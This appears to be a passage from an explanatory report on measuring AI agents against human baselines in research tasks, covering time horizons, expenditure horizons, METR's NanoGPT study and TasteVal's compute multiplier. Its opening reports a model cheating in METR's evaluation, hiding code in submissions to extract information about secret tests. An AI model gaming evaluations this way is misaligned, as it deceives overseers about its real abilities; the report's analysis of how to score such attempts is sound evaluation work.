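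Cheating can change a result far more. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests.

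| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is the easiest to reject because it counts tasks the model cheated on as solved. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, but it gives the best main result for a claim about work done within the rules. The evaluator should report the other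 figures beside it.

People also break rules, and METR discarded human attempts that used forbidden AI tools. That makes sense for estimating how long a task takes, because those attempts provide little evidence about unaided work. But in a comparison of scores, the evaluator should treat human and AI attempts alike. If the records include every submission, the evaluator can do as Jaffe and Sherburn do and remove only the submissions that broke the rules, then use the best remaining one, instead of discarding the whole attempt. They give a run with no remaining submissions the score of the weak solution.

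### Scoring the chosen result again

The highest of several scores is often partly luck. Suppose an agent writes six equally good programs, and each accuracy measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest-scoring program will appear, on average, 1.27 points better than it is. If the programs differ in quality, picking the highest-scoring one also brings a real gain, but the original scores cannot show how much of its lead is real.

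The side that tries more solutions benefits more from this luck. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), scoring a system's best candidate on the same data used to choose it inflated the score by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. The probability of wrongly ranking that system first rose from 48%, about the same as a coin toss, to 94%.

Scoring the chosen solution again, on test data or random seeds that were not used to choose it, removes the bias. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that one new score is enough to do this, although a single score can still be noisy. METR reran the final programs from its NanoGPT runs to avoid this bias. Evaluators can also split the test data in advance, so that people and agents choose a submission by its score on one part and the evaluator reports its score on the other.

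A fresh score shows how good an expert's program is, but not whether the expert would do as well again. An evaluator can test this by running an agent several more times on the same task, but would have to give an expert a new task of the same kind.

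## Comparing humans and agents on one scale of effort

A comparison at one budget shows whether humans or agents do better at that budget. With an effort curve for each side, an evaluator can also estimate how much human work it would take to match an agent's result, the budget up to which the agent is the better choice, and how much money using the agent saves. METR gives formulas for all three in a July 2026 note on metrics of agent ability.

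In an invented example, people and an agent both try to speed up a training program. If each spends x dollars, including the cost of computing, people speed it up by x/2500 percent and the agent by √x/50 percent. People gain 1% for every $2,500 they spend, while the agent has to spend four times as much to double its gain.

| Spending | Human gain | Agent gain | What people would pay for the agent's gain | Saving |
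|---|---|---|---|---|
| $156 | 0.06% | 0.25% | $625 | $469 |
| $625 | 0.25% | 0.5% | $1,250 | $625 |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% | $2,500 | $0 |
| $10,000 | 4% | 2% | $5,000 | −$5,000 |

In the formulas below, h(x) and a(x) are the percentage gains that humans and the agent achieve with x dollars. The inverses, here h⁻¹(s) = 2500s and a⁻¹(s) = 2500s², give the dollars each needs to reach a gain of s percent.

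### The binary time horizon

A binary time horizon reduces each task to a pass or a fail. The evaluator chooses a reference score for the task, finds out how long people need to reach it, and checks whether the agent reaches it within a fixed budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, followed by fitting a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/H)))

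Here t is the human time for the task, H is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages roughly 0.6 on the original task suite. At that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. METR considers a horizon meaningless on a benchmark where most models have a β below 0.25. With a β of 0.25, the same agent's 80% horizon would be under three minutes.

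The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. Tasks of the same length can also differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

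The result also depends on the agent's budget, which the definition doesn't specify. Suppose the invented task has four pass marks, at gains of 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. People need about 4, 8, 17 and 33 hours to reach them, with their time priced at $150 an hour. With $625, the agent passes the first two marks, for a horizon of about 8 hours. If it can spend as much on each mark as people did, it passes three, for a horizon of about 17 hours. With $10,000, it passes all four.

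The method stops working at that point because fitting the curve requires tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A suite can also have too few tasks near the agent's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's data, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025.

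### Measures that use the whole curve

Instead of a pass mark, an evaluator can compare the agent's score with the whole human curve. The human-equivalent effort of that score is what people would have to spend to match it:

human-equivalent effort = h⁻¹(a(x))

The agent gains 0.5% for $625, while people would need $1,250, or about eight hours of work, to gain the same amount. This measure gives more information per run than a pass/fail score, but it requires human scores at many levels of effort. It is undefined if the agent scores higher than any person did, and ambiguous where the human curve is flat. If people make no progress between their tenth and twentieth hours, a matching score could correspond to anything from 10 to 20 hours of human work.

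The expenditure horizon compares the two sides at equal budgets:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which a(x) ≥ h(x)

In the invented pair, the expenditure horizon is $2,500, where the human and the agent both gain 1%. The estimate is unstable if the curves are nearly parallel where they meet, because a small error in either one then moves the crossing a long way. The horizon is also not necessarily a sensible amount to spend on the agent, since at that point using the agent saves no money compared with using the human.

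For a budget decision, the cost saving is more useful:

cost saving = the largest value of h⁻¹(a(x)) − x

With the invented curves, this saving is the largest value of 50√x − x, which is $625, at a spend of $625. Another dollar buys more from the agent than from people until that point, and less after it. A laboratory that wants a 1% gain could spend $625 on the agent for the first half and $1,250 on people for the second, a total of $1,875 instead of $2,500. This assumes that the agent's work doesn't make the remaining improvements harder for people to find. METR agrees that the saving is closer to an agent's economic value, but prefers the expenditure horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

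The last measure fixes the score and compares what each side pays for it:

relative cost = h⁻¹(s) / a⁻¹(s)

In the invented pair, this relative cost equals 1/s, where s is the gain in percent. The agent costs a quarter as much as the human at a gain of 0.25%, half as much at 0.5%, the same at 1%, and twice as much at 2%. A single relative cost can therefore mislead unless the report states the score it applies to, and it is better to give relative costs at several scores. The measure can't be calculated if either side never reaches the chosen score.

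### When agents win at every budget

Suppose a new agent gains x/1000 percent on a budget of x, 2.5 times what people gain on the same budget. Given the same budget as people, it passes every mark, so the binary time horizon has no upper limit. The curves never cross, so there is no expenditure horizon. The saving is 1.5 times what the agent spends, so it has no largest value. Human-equivalent effort still works, but only up to the highest score that people reached. Relative cost is 2.5 at every score, so it is the best measure to report.

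This has already happened on some research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending for four tasks on which an agent proposes experiments and a second, fixed agent carries them out. Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at lower cost, so they report that its expenditure horizon is not well defined within the budgets they observed. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, against the $9,123 average for an expert. If both averages held on a task where Opus 5.5 finished ahead, it would be at least 32 times cheaper at the expert's final score. (The study's main measure, the compute multiplier, applies the same idea to computing time.)

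These runs stopped after 40 GPU-hours, so people might still overtake Opus 5.5 with more GPU time, though Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear evidence of this. An evaluator in this position can state the largest budget tested and report that the curves did not cross up to that point.

### METR's NanoGPT study

In July 2026, METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records. No one had tracked what those records cost, so METR had to reconstruct the human curve.

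METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. For six records, they recalled spending 142 hours on gains that add up to 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours involved, which gave about 10 hours for each 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times Claude's, so METR multiplied Claude's estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

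The two estimates agree partly because METR calibrated one against the other. They agree much less on individual records. For example, one contributor reported 40 hours for a record that the judge estimated at around seven. METR's instructions to the judge also included example efforts ranging from half an hour to 35 hours or more, which may have influenced its estimates.

The human cost is probably higher than $2,500. One contributor estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. If all six records in the interviews took that much extra time, a 1% speedup would take about 31 hours, worth $4,700. The $2,500 estimate also leaves out people who tried and never set a record. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speedup, but this is little evidence about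 people outside the 38. Leaving out GPU costs matters less, because the two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, less than a tenth of the value of their time.

For the agent curves, METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, for one long run each. Each model started from record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds, and had 32 GPUs throughout. It could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and computing over five days, and the scaffold prompted it to continue if it tried to finish early.

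To remove lucky timings, METR took every solution with claimed progress, along with the three best from each $500 of spending, and reran each one at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 still had a gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had a gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

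Some of the surviving gains would be no use to the project. The speedrun's maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewritten data loader but would reject its trick of freezing part of the model once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target, because the trick is too closely fitted to that target. METR estimates that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's could be merged. An expenditure horizon can't exceed what people would pay for the agent's largest gain, so counting only the mergeable part would limit the horizons to about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

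The same limit supports METR's claim that its inefficient scaffold hardly affects the result, at least if a 1% gain really costs people $2,500. Experiments made up most of the cost, and the agents probably ran more of them than they needed. Even if the experiments had been free, Opus 4.8's horizon could only have risen from $3,300 to about $3,750, because people could achieve its full 1.5% gain for that amount. The saving could grow much more than the horizon, since the agent would reach the same gain for less money.

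Each model had only one run, so the $1,000 gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. METR's error bands cover noise in the scores but not differences between runs. The starting program also contained some earlier agents' improvements, which probably left less for these agents to find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the study did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already out. The horizons are best treated as rough values for models from before the summer of 2026.

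### Errors in the human curve

METR argues that its method is fairly robust to errors in the human cost, for two reasons. If two models' returns diminish at the same rate, the ratio between their horizons should stay about the same when the human cost changes. An error should also affect the gain at the crossing less than it affects the horizon, because agents' curves flatten out.

Both arguments work for the invented agent. If a 1% gain costs people C dollars, the curves cross at a horizon of C²/2500 dollars, where the gain is C/2500 percent. Doubling the human cost from $2,500 to $5,000 raises the horizon from $2,500 to $10,000 but the gain only from 1% to 2%. A second agent that gains √x/60 percent from x dollars would have a horizon 31% shorter than the first agent's at any human cost.

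The real curves have a less convenient shape. METR recalculated the horizons of its two best models for three human costs. Dividing each horizon by the human cost of 1% gives the gain at the crossing.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
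| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If METR's $2,500 estimate of the human cost is too low, its second argument holds up well. Raising the cost to $10,000 roughly quadruples the horizons but hardly changes the gains. The $14,400 is more than any agent could spend, so it is presumably based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would make no further progress. If the estimate is too high, the argument fails. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is 27 times shorter than at $2,500, and its gain at the crossing is 11 times smaller. METR describes the ranking as "roughly preserved", but it contains only two models, and their order reverses at $1,000.

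METR's $2,500 estimate of the human cost is less likely to be too high than too low, because it leaves out so much human effort, but it could be too high. The 95% interval for the correction to the AI judge's estimates runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone puts the human cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. The horizons collapse at some assumed cost between $1,000 and $2,500, but METR's figures do not show where. METR concedes that the horizons are fairly sensitive to the assumed cost, but defends $2,500 as a useful yardstick. That seems reasonable for following one problem over time, but a single horizon should be quoted together with the human cost it assumes.

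The choice of people matters as much as the hours they work. METR's human line represents contributors who already know the project. One of them needed about 70 hours for his first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process. At $150 an hour, a newcomer's labor would cost about $10,500 before he made any gain, so any agent with a real gain would be ahead of him at least until then.

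### Why agents have tended to lead at small budgets

In RE-Bench, *PaperBench* and the NanoGPT study, agents led early and people overtook them later. Part of the reason is that agents are faster and cheaper than people on work they can do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88% less time than people on general office and technical tasks that both completed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. People also start slowly on unfamiliar problems, as the experts in RE-Bench did.

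Agents' low cost explains their early lead but not why people catch up. If an agent beats a person at $1,000, we might expect two agent runs, costing $2,000, to beat a person at $2,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that agents run out of improvements they can find. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while agents pick faster but can reach only the low ones.

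share of apples left = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach only 30% of the apples but work ten times as fast per dollar, with a rate of 1 per $1,000 against 0.1 for people. After $1,000, an agent has picked 19% of all apples, and people would have picked 10%. They are level at 29% after about $3,430. After $10,000, the agent has picked 30% and people would have picked 63%. Spending a second $3,430 on the agent would add less than one percentage point, because almost no low apples are left. Spending it on people instead would add about 20 points, nearly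 all from the high branches.

In *Expenditure on Agents*, a partly unfinished note, Cunningham (2026) makes the related claim that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. GPT-5's results partly fit this claim. It failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more retries would probably not have helped much on those. But it had mixed results on another third, where retries do help.

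Agents' curves can also flatten for reasons unrelated to what the agents are able to do. In one of the two shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then never changed its approach, although it had 110 hours left. A time limit may also flatten the curve. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests agents that write training tasks for other models. Raising the limit from 45 minutes to three hours increased one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let the agent try its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty, which it could not do by reasoning alone.

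The curves of two agents can also cross. On the scientific coding tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% after ten minutes and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%, but Fable overtook it after about 31 minutes. A crossing is therefore not evidence of a specifically human ability, since it can also occur when one system works quickly and stops early while another keeps going.

### What would count against the apple-picking model

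The apple-picking model is hard to test because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so anything an agent achieves counts as a low apple. Even the TasteVal result, where agents beat experts at every budget, fits the model if nearly all the improvements available in 40 GPU-hours are low apples.

Humans and agents can be compared by rating how deep each improvement is, regardless of who found it. METR (2026) rated the first 77 speedrun records on a scale from shallow changes, such as adjusting one setting, to breakthroughs, such as Muon. The four records credited to AI agents were all shallow or moderate, but METR notes that recent human records are similar, so four are too few to show a difference. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in any of 540 agent submissions or in the human submissions, so depth cannot explain who won.

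The model also makes predictions that don't depend on labelling ideas. In the model, people pick apples at every height, so earlier human work should reduce future gains by the same proportion for humans and agents, leaving the crossing unchanged. Earlier agent work should shorten the horizon sharply. An evaluator could test this by starting the same agent from several points in a project's history and comparing its horizons. METR tried starting from the much older record 12, but had to discard the results because the AI models recalled later records.

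Restarting an agent from its own best solution is a cheaper test. In the numerical example, the second run would gain almost nothing. If a real agent kept improving as much per dollar as people do through several restarts, with every gain rescored, the model would be wrong about that task. METR's curves don't settle whether this happens. METR describes them as typically L-shaped, as the model predicts, but also reports that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars.

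## Building a baseline from humans who use AI

A human baseline also depends on which tools participants may use. METR banned language models for HCAST but allowed them for RE-Bench, so the two sets of human results reflect different ways of working. Banning AI gives a cleaner measure of what people can do without it, but there are good reasons to allow it.

### Why evaluators allow AI

If researchers normally work with AI, an unaided expert's performance does not represent what a company's staff would achieve on the same job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this figure that coding agents more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. That is a strong assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.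 Still, such a large increase is hard to explain unless most of the staff use AI routinely.

A ban on AI use is also hard to enforce on tasks that last for hours or days, because many editors and search engines now have AI assistants built in. Screen recordings like those METR used for HCAST catch some breaches, but they don't show what someone does on a phone. If some participants use AI secretly, the evaluator has a hybrid baseline without knowing it.

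A ban on AI can also change who takes part and which tasks they submit. METR (2026) found this in a follow-up to its 2025 trial of developer productivity. Starting in August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Developers were harder to recruit than before because more of them did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

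The ten developers who returned from the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the trial were those with the most to gain from AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial method "now unreliable".

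The bias could be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%, but if the developer leaves the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

Besides the ban, lower pay probably contributed by making people less willing to do tedious work. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, but it believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more. Its suggested remedies include better pay and shorter, more intensive sessions.

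The evaluator chooses the tasks in a research baseline, so participants cannot hold any back, but they can refuse the job or quit. An unaided baseline then represents only experts who are willing to work without AI. The direction of this bias is unclear, because these experts may be unusually good at writing code by themselves or out of touch with current methods. An evaluator who bans AI should report how many of the invited experts declined and how many gave the ban as their reason.

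### Free use of an assistant

"Humans with AI" can mean several divisions of labour.

| Design | What people do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Whatever they choose not to delegate | Whatever they delegate |
| Human designs, AI implements | Choose experiments and interpret the results | Writes and runs the code |
| AI proposes, human selects | Pick the best proposals | Generates the proposals |
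| AI explains, human decides | Make the decision | Explains the evidence and the options |
| Cheaper of the two | Complete the tasks they can do more cheaply | Completes the rest |

Letting people use AI freely comes closest to how they work outside a test. In AppSci-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues gave each task to two people who had not written it and let them use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 however they wished within the four-hour limit. Participants could also test whether their program connected properly to the evaluation, but they could not see the benchmark's code.

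Much of these participants' own work was questioning the simulated customer. They typically exchanged more than 20 messages with the customer in an attempt and kept asking questions as they built, whereas the agent tended to ask first and then build. On each of three tasks, the participant who drew out more of the customer's requirements scored higher than the other. On bank customer service, for example, one drew out 92% of the requirements and scored 0.21, while the other drew out 46% and scored 0.09. With only three pairs, this could easily be a coincidence. Final scores also do not show how much of the building each participant left to Claude Code, and an evaluator would need the assistant's logs to find out.

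An evaluator should also run the permitted assistant by itself. Srivastava and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, the scaffold that participants had used, and on compliance review it did at least about as well as people working with it. People averaged 0.54. For Opus 4.8 alone, the researchers took the lowest score of three builds on each test item, and those scores averaged 0.53. Its ordinary average cannot be lower than that. The same measure gave 0.63 on questions about a customer database and 0.65 on records of customer calls, compared with 0.60 for people on both tasks. People appear clearly ahead on compliance review in the published human comparison, but the agent there used Opus 4.8 in the researchers' own scaffold, where it averaged 0.35.

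The people were still more reliable, since one of Opus 4.8's builds for the airline task in Claude Code scored zero. They also probably had much more time, as the median Opus 4.8 build in the researchers' scaffold took just over 13 minutes.

### People design the experiments and an AI runs them

TasteVal divides the work much more strictly, because Jaffe and Sherburn want to measure research judgement separately from coding. They focus on experimental taste, by which they mean skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. Each attempt has a Researcher, who is either a human expert or the model under test, and a Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. An experiment goes through four steps:

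1. The Researcher describes the experiment in words, without writing code.
2. An AI monitor rejects the description if it dictates low-level details of the code or leaves research decisions to the Coder.
3. The Coder writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. A second monitor checks that the report contains no research advice and no scores on the hidden test data.
4. The Researcher reads the report, including a score on separate validation data, and designs the next experiment.

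The Coder has no information about whether it is working for a person or a model. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking while the GPU is idle counts only toward the 120-hour limit, so people and models can both plan carefully without using GPU time.

The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models from scratch, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages.

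The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, while knowing only roughly what the problem would be. The baseline therefore represents specialists who have just refreshed their knowledge, whereas METR's contractors were skilled newcomers.

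TasteVal's baseline is hybrid for coding but not for research judgement, because the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. It therefore cannot show how a model compares with an expert who discusses ideas with a chatbot, as many researchers now do.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure compares how much GPU time the two sides need to reach the same score:

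compute multiplier = GPU-hours the experts need to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker attempt's final score. They count the weaker attempt's whole budget, but only the time the stronger attempt took to reach that score. Suppose the best expert finishes with a normalised score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 GPU-hours and finishes with 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model had instead finished with 0.5 after 40 GPU-hours, and the expert had reached 0.5 after 10, its multiplier would be 10 / 40 = 0.25.

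Each model has six runs per task. The overall figure is a geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1. The comparison favours the experts because, at each score, it sets the fastest of the two or more experts who attempted the task against the model's average run.

A direct comparison ignores everything a model achieves after it passes the experts, so it is of little use for models that pass them early. In the first example, the multiplier would still be 2 if the model had finished with 3 instead of 1.5. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into a comparison with the experts, using models that they can compare with both. If a new model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.25 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier would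 be 2.5. The figures for the newest models are therefore partly inferred, on the assumption that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score on a task.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 0.5 |
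| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 0.4 |
| Best expert per task | 1 | 1 | 48.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23.1 | 0.4 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Its lead in final score is much smaller than its lead in compute, as expected if scores improve slowly near the end of the budget. A run costs $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Most of the difference is labour, since the median expert worked 67 hours and the average pay was $119 an hour.

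The counts of experiments are hard to compare because experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so its research habits were worse than the experts' in this respect, even though its multiplier was higher.

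About 12% of the best experts' proposals were rejected, compared with about 2% for Opus 5.5. Across all the human runs, three-quarters of rejections were for descriptions that left out too much. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten, so people seem to have learned during the test how to write for the Coder. Rejections use no GPU time, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not consider them clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back. But they did take up the experts' time and try their patience, and practice before the test would have prevented many of them.

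### Does splitting the roles lower scores?

A Researcher who cannot see the code might miss problems that would be obvious to someone running the experiments directly. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks, with six runs per task. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 with the roles split, a ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. They found no sign that splitting the roles lowers scores, but they could not rule out a loss of up to about 30%. The split version cost $190 per run, compared with $101 for the single agent.

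This test provides little evidence of how the split affects people, because no expert attempted the tasks without it. People may well lose more from it than models do. In TasteVal, the Researcher can ask another AI system, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress. Every expert used the Liaison, asking a median of 28 questions, while models used it in 69% of runs, asking a median of four questions in those runs. The experts apparently wanted to know more about what was happening than they could learn from the reports. An evaluator could measure the split's effect on people by letting a few experts work directly on the machine, with the same version of the coding assistant.

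### How much the result depends on the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn say that the multiplier is relative to the skill of their experts. Their sensitivity tests vary the budget, the set of models and how they link models to the experts, but not the experts' skill. Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 with any budget from 10 to 40 GPU-hours.

By definition, the multiplier depends on the experts' skill. If better experts needed half as much GPU time to reach every score, every model's multiplier would halve, and Opus 5.5 would fall from 2.30 to 1.15. Experts 2.3 times as efficient as these would match it. It is hard to say how rare such experts are. The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, an average of three per task, and the best of three people drawn at random from a field is on average at its 75th percentile.

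An evaluator can get some idea of how much the multiplier depends on the choice of expert by recalculating it from existing data with the second-best expert on each task. If it rises from 2.3 to 3, the choice matters moderately. If it rises to 10, one more good recruit could change the conclusion.

The multiplier's growth rate should be less sensitive to the experts' skill than its level is. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. If the experts were twice as efficient at every score, all the multipliers would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. The rate could change if the better experts' advantage were larger at high scores than at low ones.

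The baseline also applies only to the version of the task that the experts attempted. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, because real research often has no clear measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores and would probably have done worse without them too, so 0.54 understates how Opus 5.0 compares with people. A fair comparison would need new human attempts under the same conditions.

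### AI proposes and a human selects

In some designs, people only select from the AI's output. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, reviewers scored research ideas from people and from a language model. In one condition, a person reranked the AI's ideas to decide which went forward. The table shows how far the average scores were above or below those of human ideas.

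| Reviewers' score | AI ideas | AI ideas reranked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.94 | +0.86 |
| Excitement | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Feasibility | −0.29 | −0.08 |
| Effectiveness | +0.42 | +0.39 |
| Overall | +0.24 | +0.66 |

Human reranking of the AI ideas seems to have added 0.42 to their overall score. Their lead over human ideas was statistically significant with reranking (p = 0.01) but not without it (p = 0.36). Neither test compared the two sets of AI ideas with each other, so the 0.42 could still be due to chance. The scores are also opinions about ideas, and an idea that looks good can fail when somebody tries it.

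This design takes little human time because selecting an idea is much faster than developing one. But the result depends heavily on who selects and, as with any best-of-k score, on how many ideas they see. Evaluators should therefore fix the number of proposals and the reading time, and have at least two people select independently. If the agent under test selects from its own proposals, it should have the same number to choose from.

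### AI explains and a human decides

*SciPivot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of choice, using 248 decisions from 26 research projects that AI agents carried out under the supervision of senior researchers. In each case, a senior researcher had corrected the agent's plan. In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model, and a later check found that the scoring program had failed to extract the answers.

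For the human baseline, 13 PhD students and postdocs who had not worked on the projects read each project's record up to the correction. They then chose between the agent's plan and the corrected one, without knowing which was which. An AI assistant, by default GPT-5.6 Terra, could explain the record and the differences between the plans, but the participant made the final choice. The protocol does not give a time limit.

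Participants picked the corrected plan in 182 of the 248 cases, or 73.4%. The best model result with the same records was 63.5%, from GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting, and guessing would give 50%. Terra, the default assistant, scored 29.2% alone at medium effort, so participants cannot have reached their score just by copying its choices. Sun and colleagues found that models often accepted mistaken explanations in the project notes. At medium effort, the five models averaged 39.2% with the record and 55.8% with only the two plans. An assistant that explains the record may pass on the same mistakes, which the person then has to notice.

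The ten-point gap between people and the best model is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied, which removed most of those that models reliably got right or wrong. Four of the five models then did worse than guessing at medium effort, so the remaining cases may be unusually hard for models, though nobody selected them to be hard for people. Sun and colleagues rightly say that the scores do not describe research decisions in general. A fairer comparison would choose the cases before running any models, or select them using models other than those being tested.

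### Giving each task to the cheaper side

People and models do not have to work together to form a hybrid baseline. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calculates the cheapest way to get a correct solution to each problem, whether from a model or from a human expert:

baseline cost = the lower of (the expert's cost, the cheapest model's expected cost per correct solution)

A model's expected cost per correct solution depends on how often it succeeds. If each attempt costs $5 and one in ten succeeds, a correct solution takes ten attempts and costs $50 on average. Three invented tasks show how the baseline works.

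| Task | Model's cost per attempt | Model's success rate | Model's expected cost | Expert's cost | Cheaper side |
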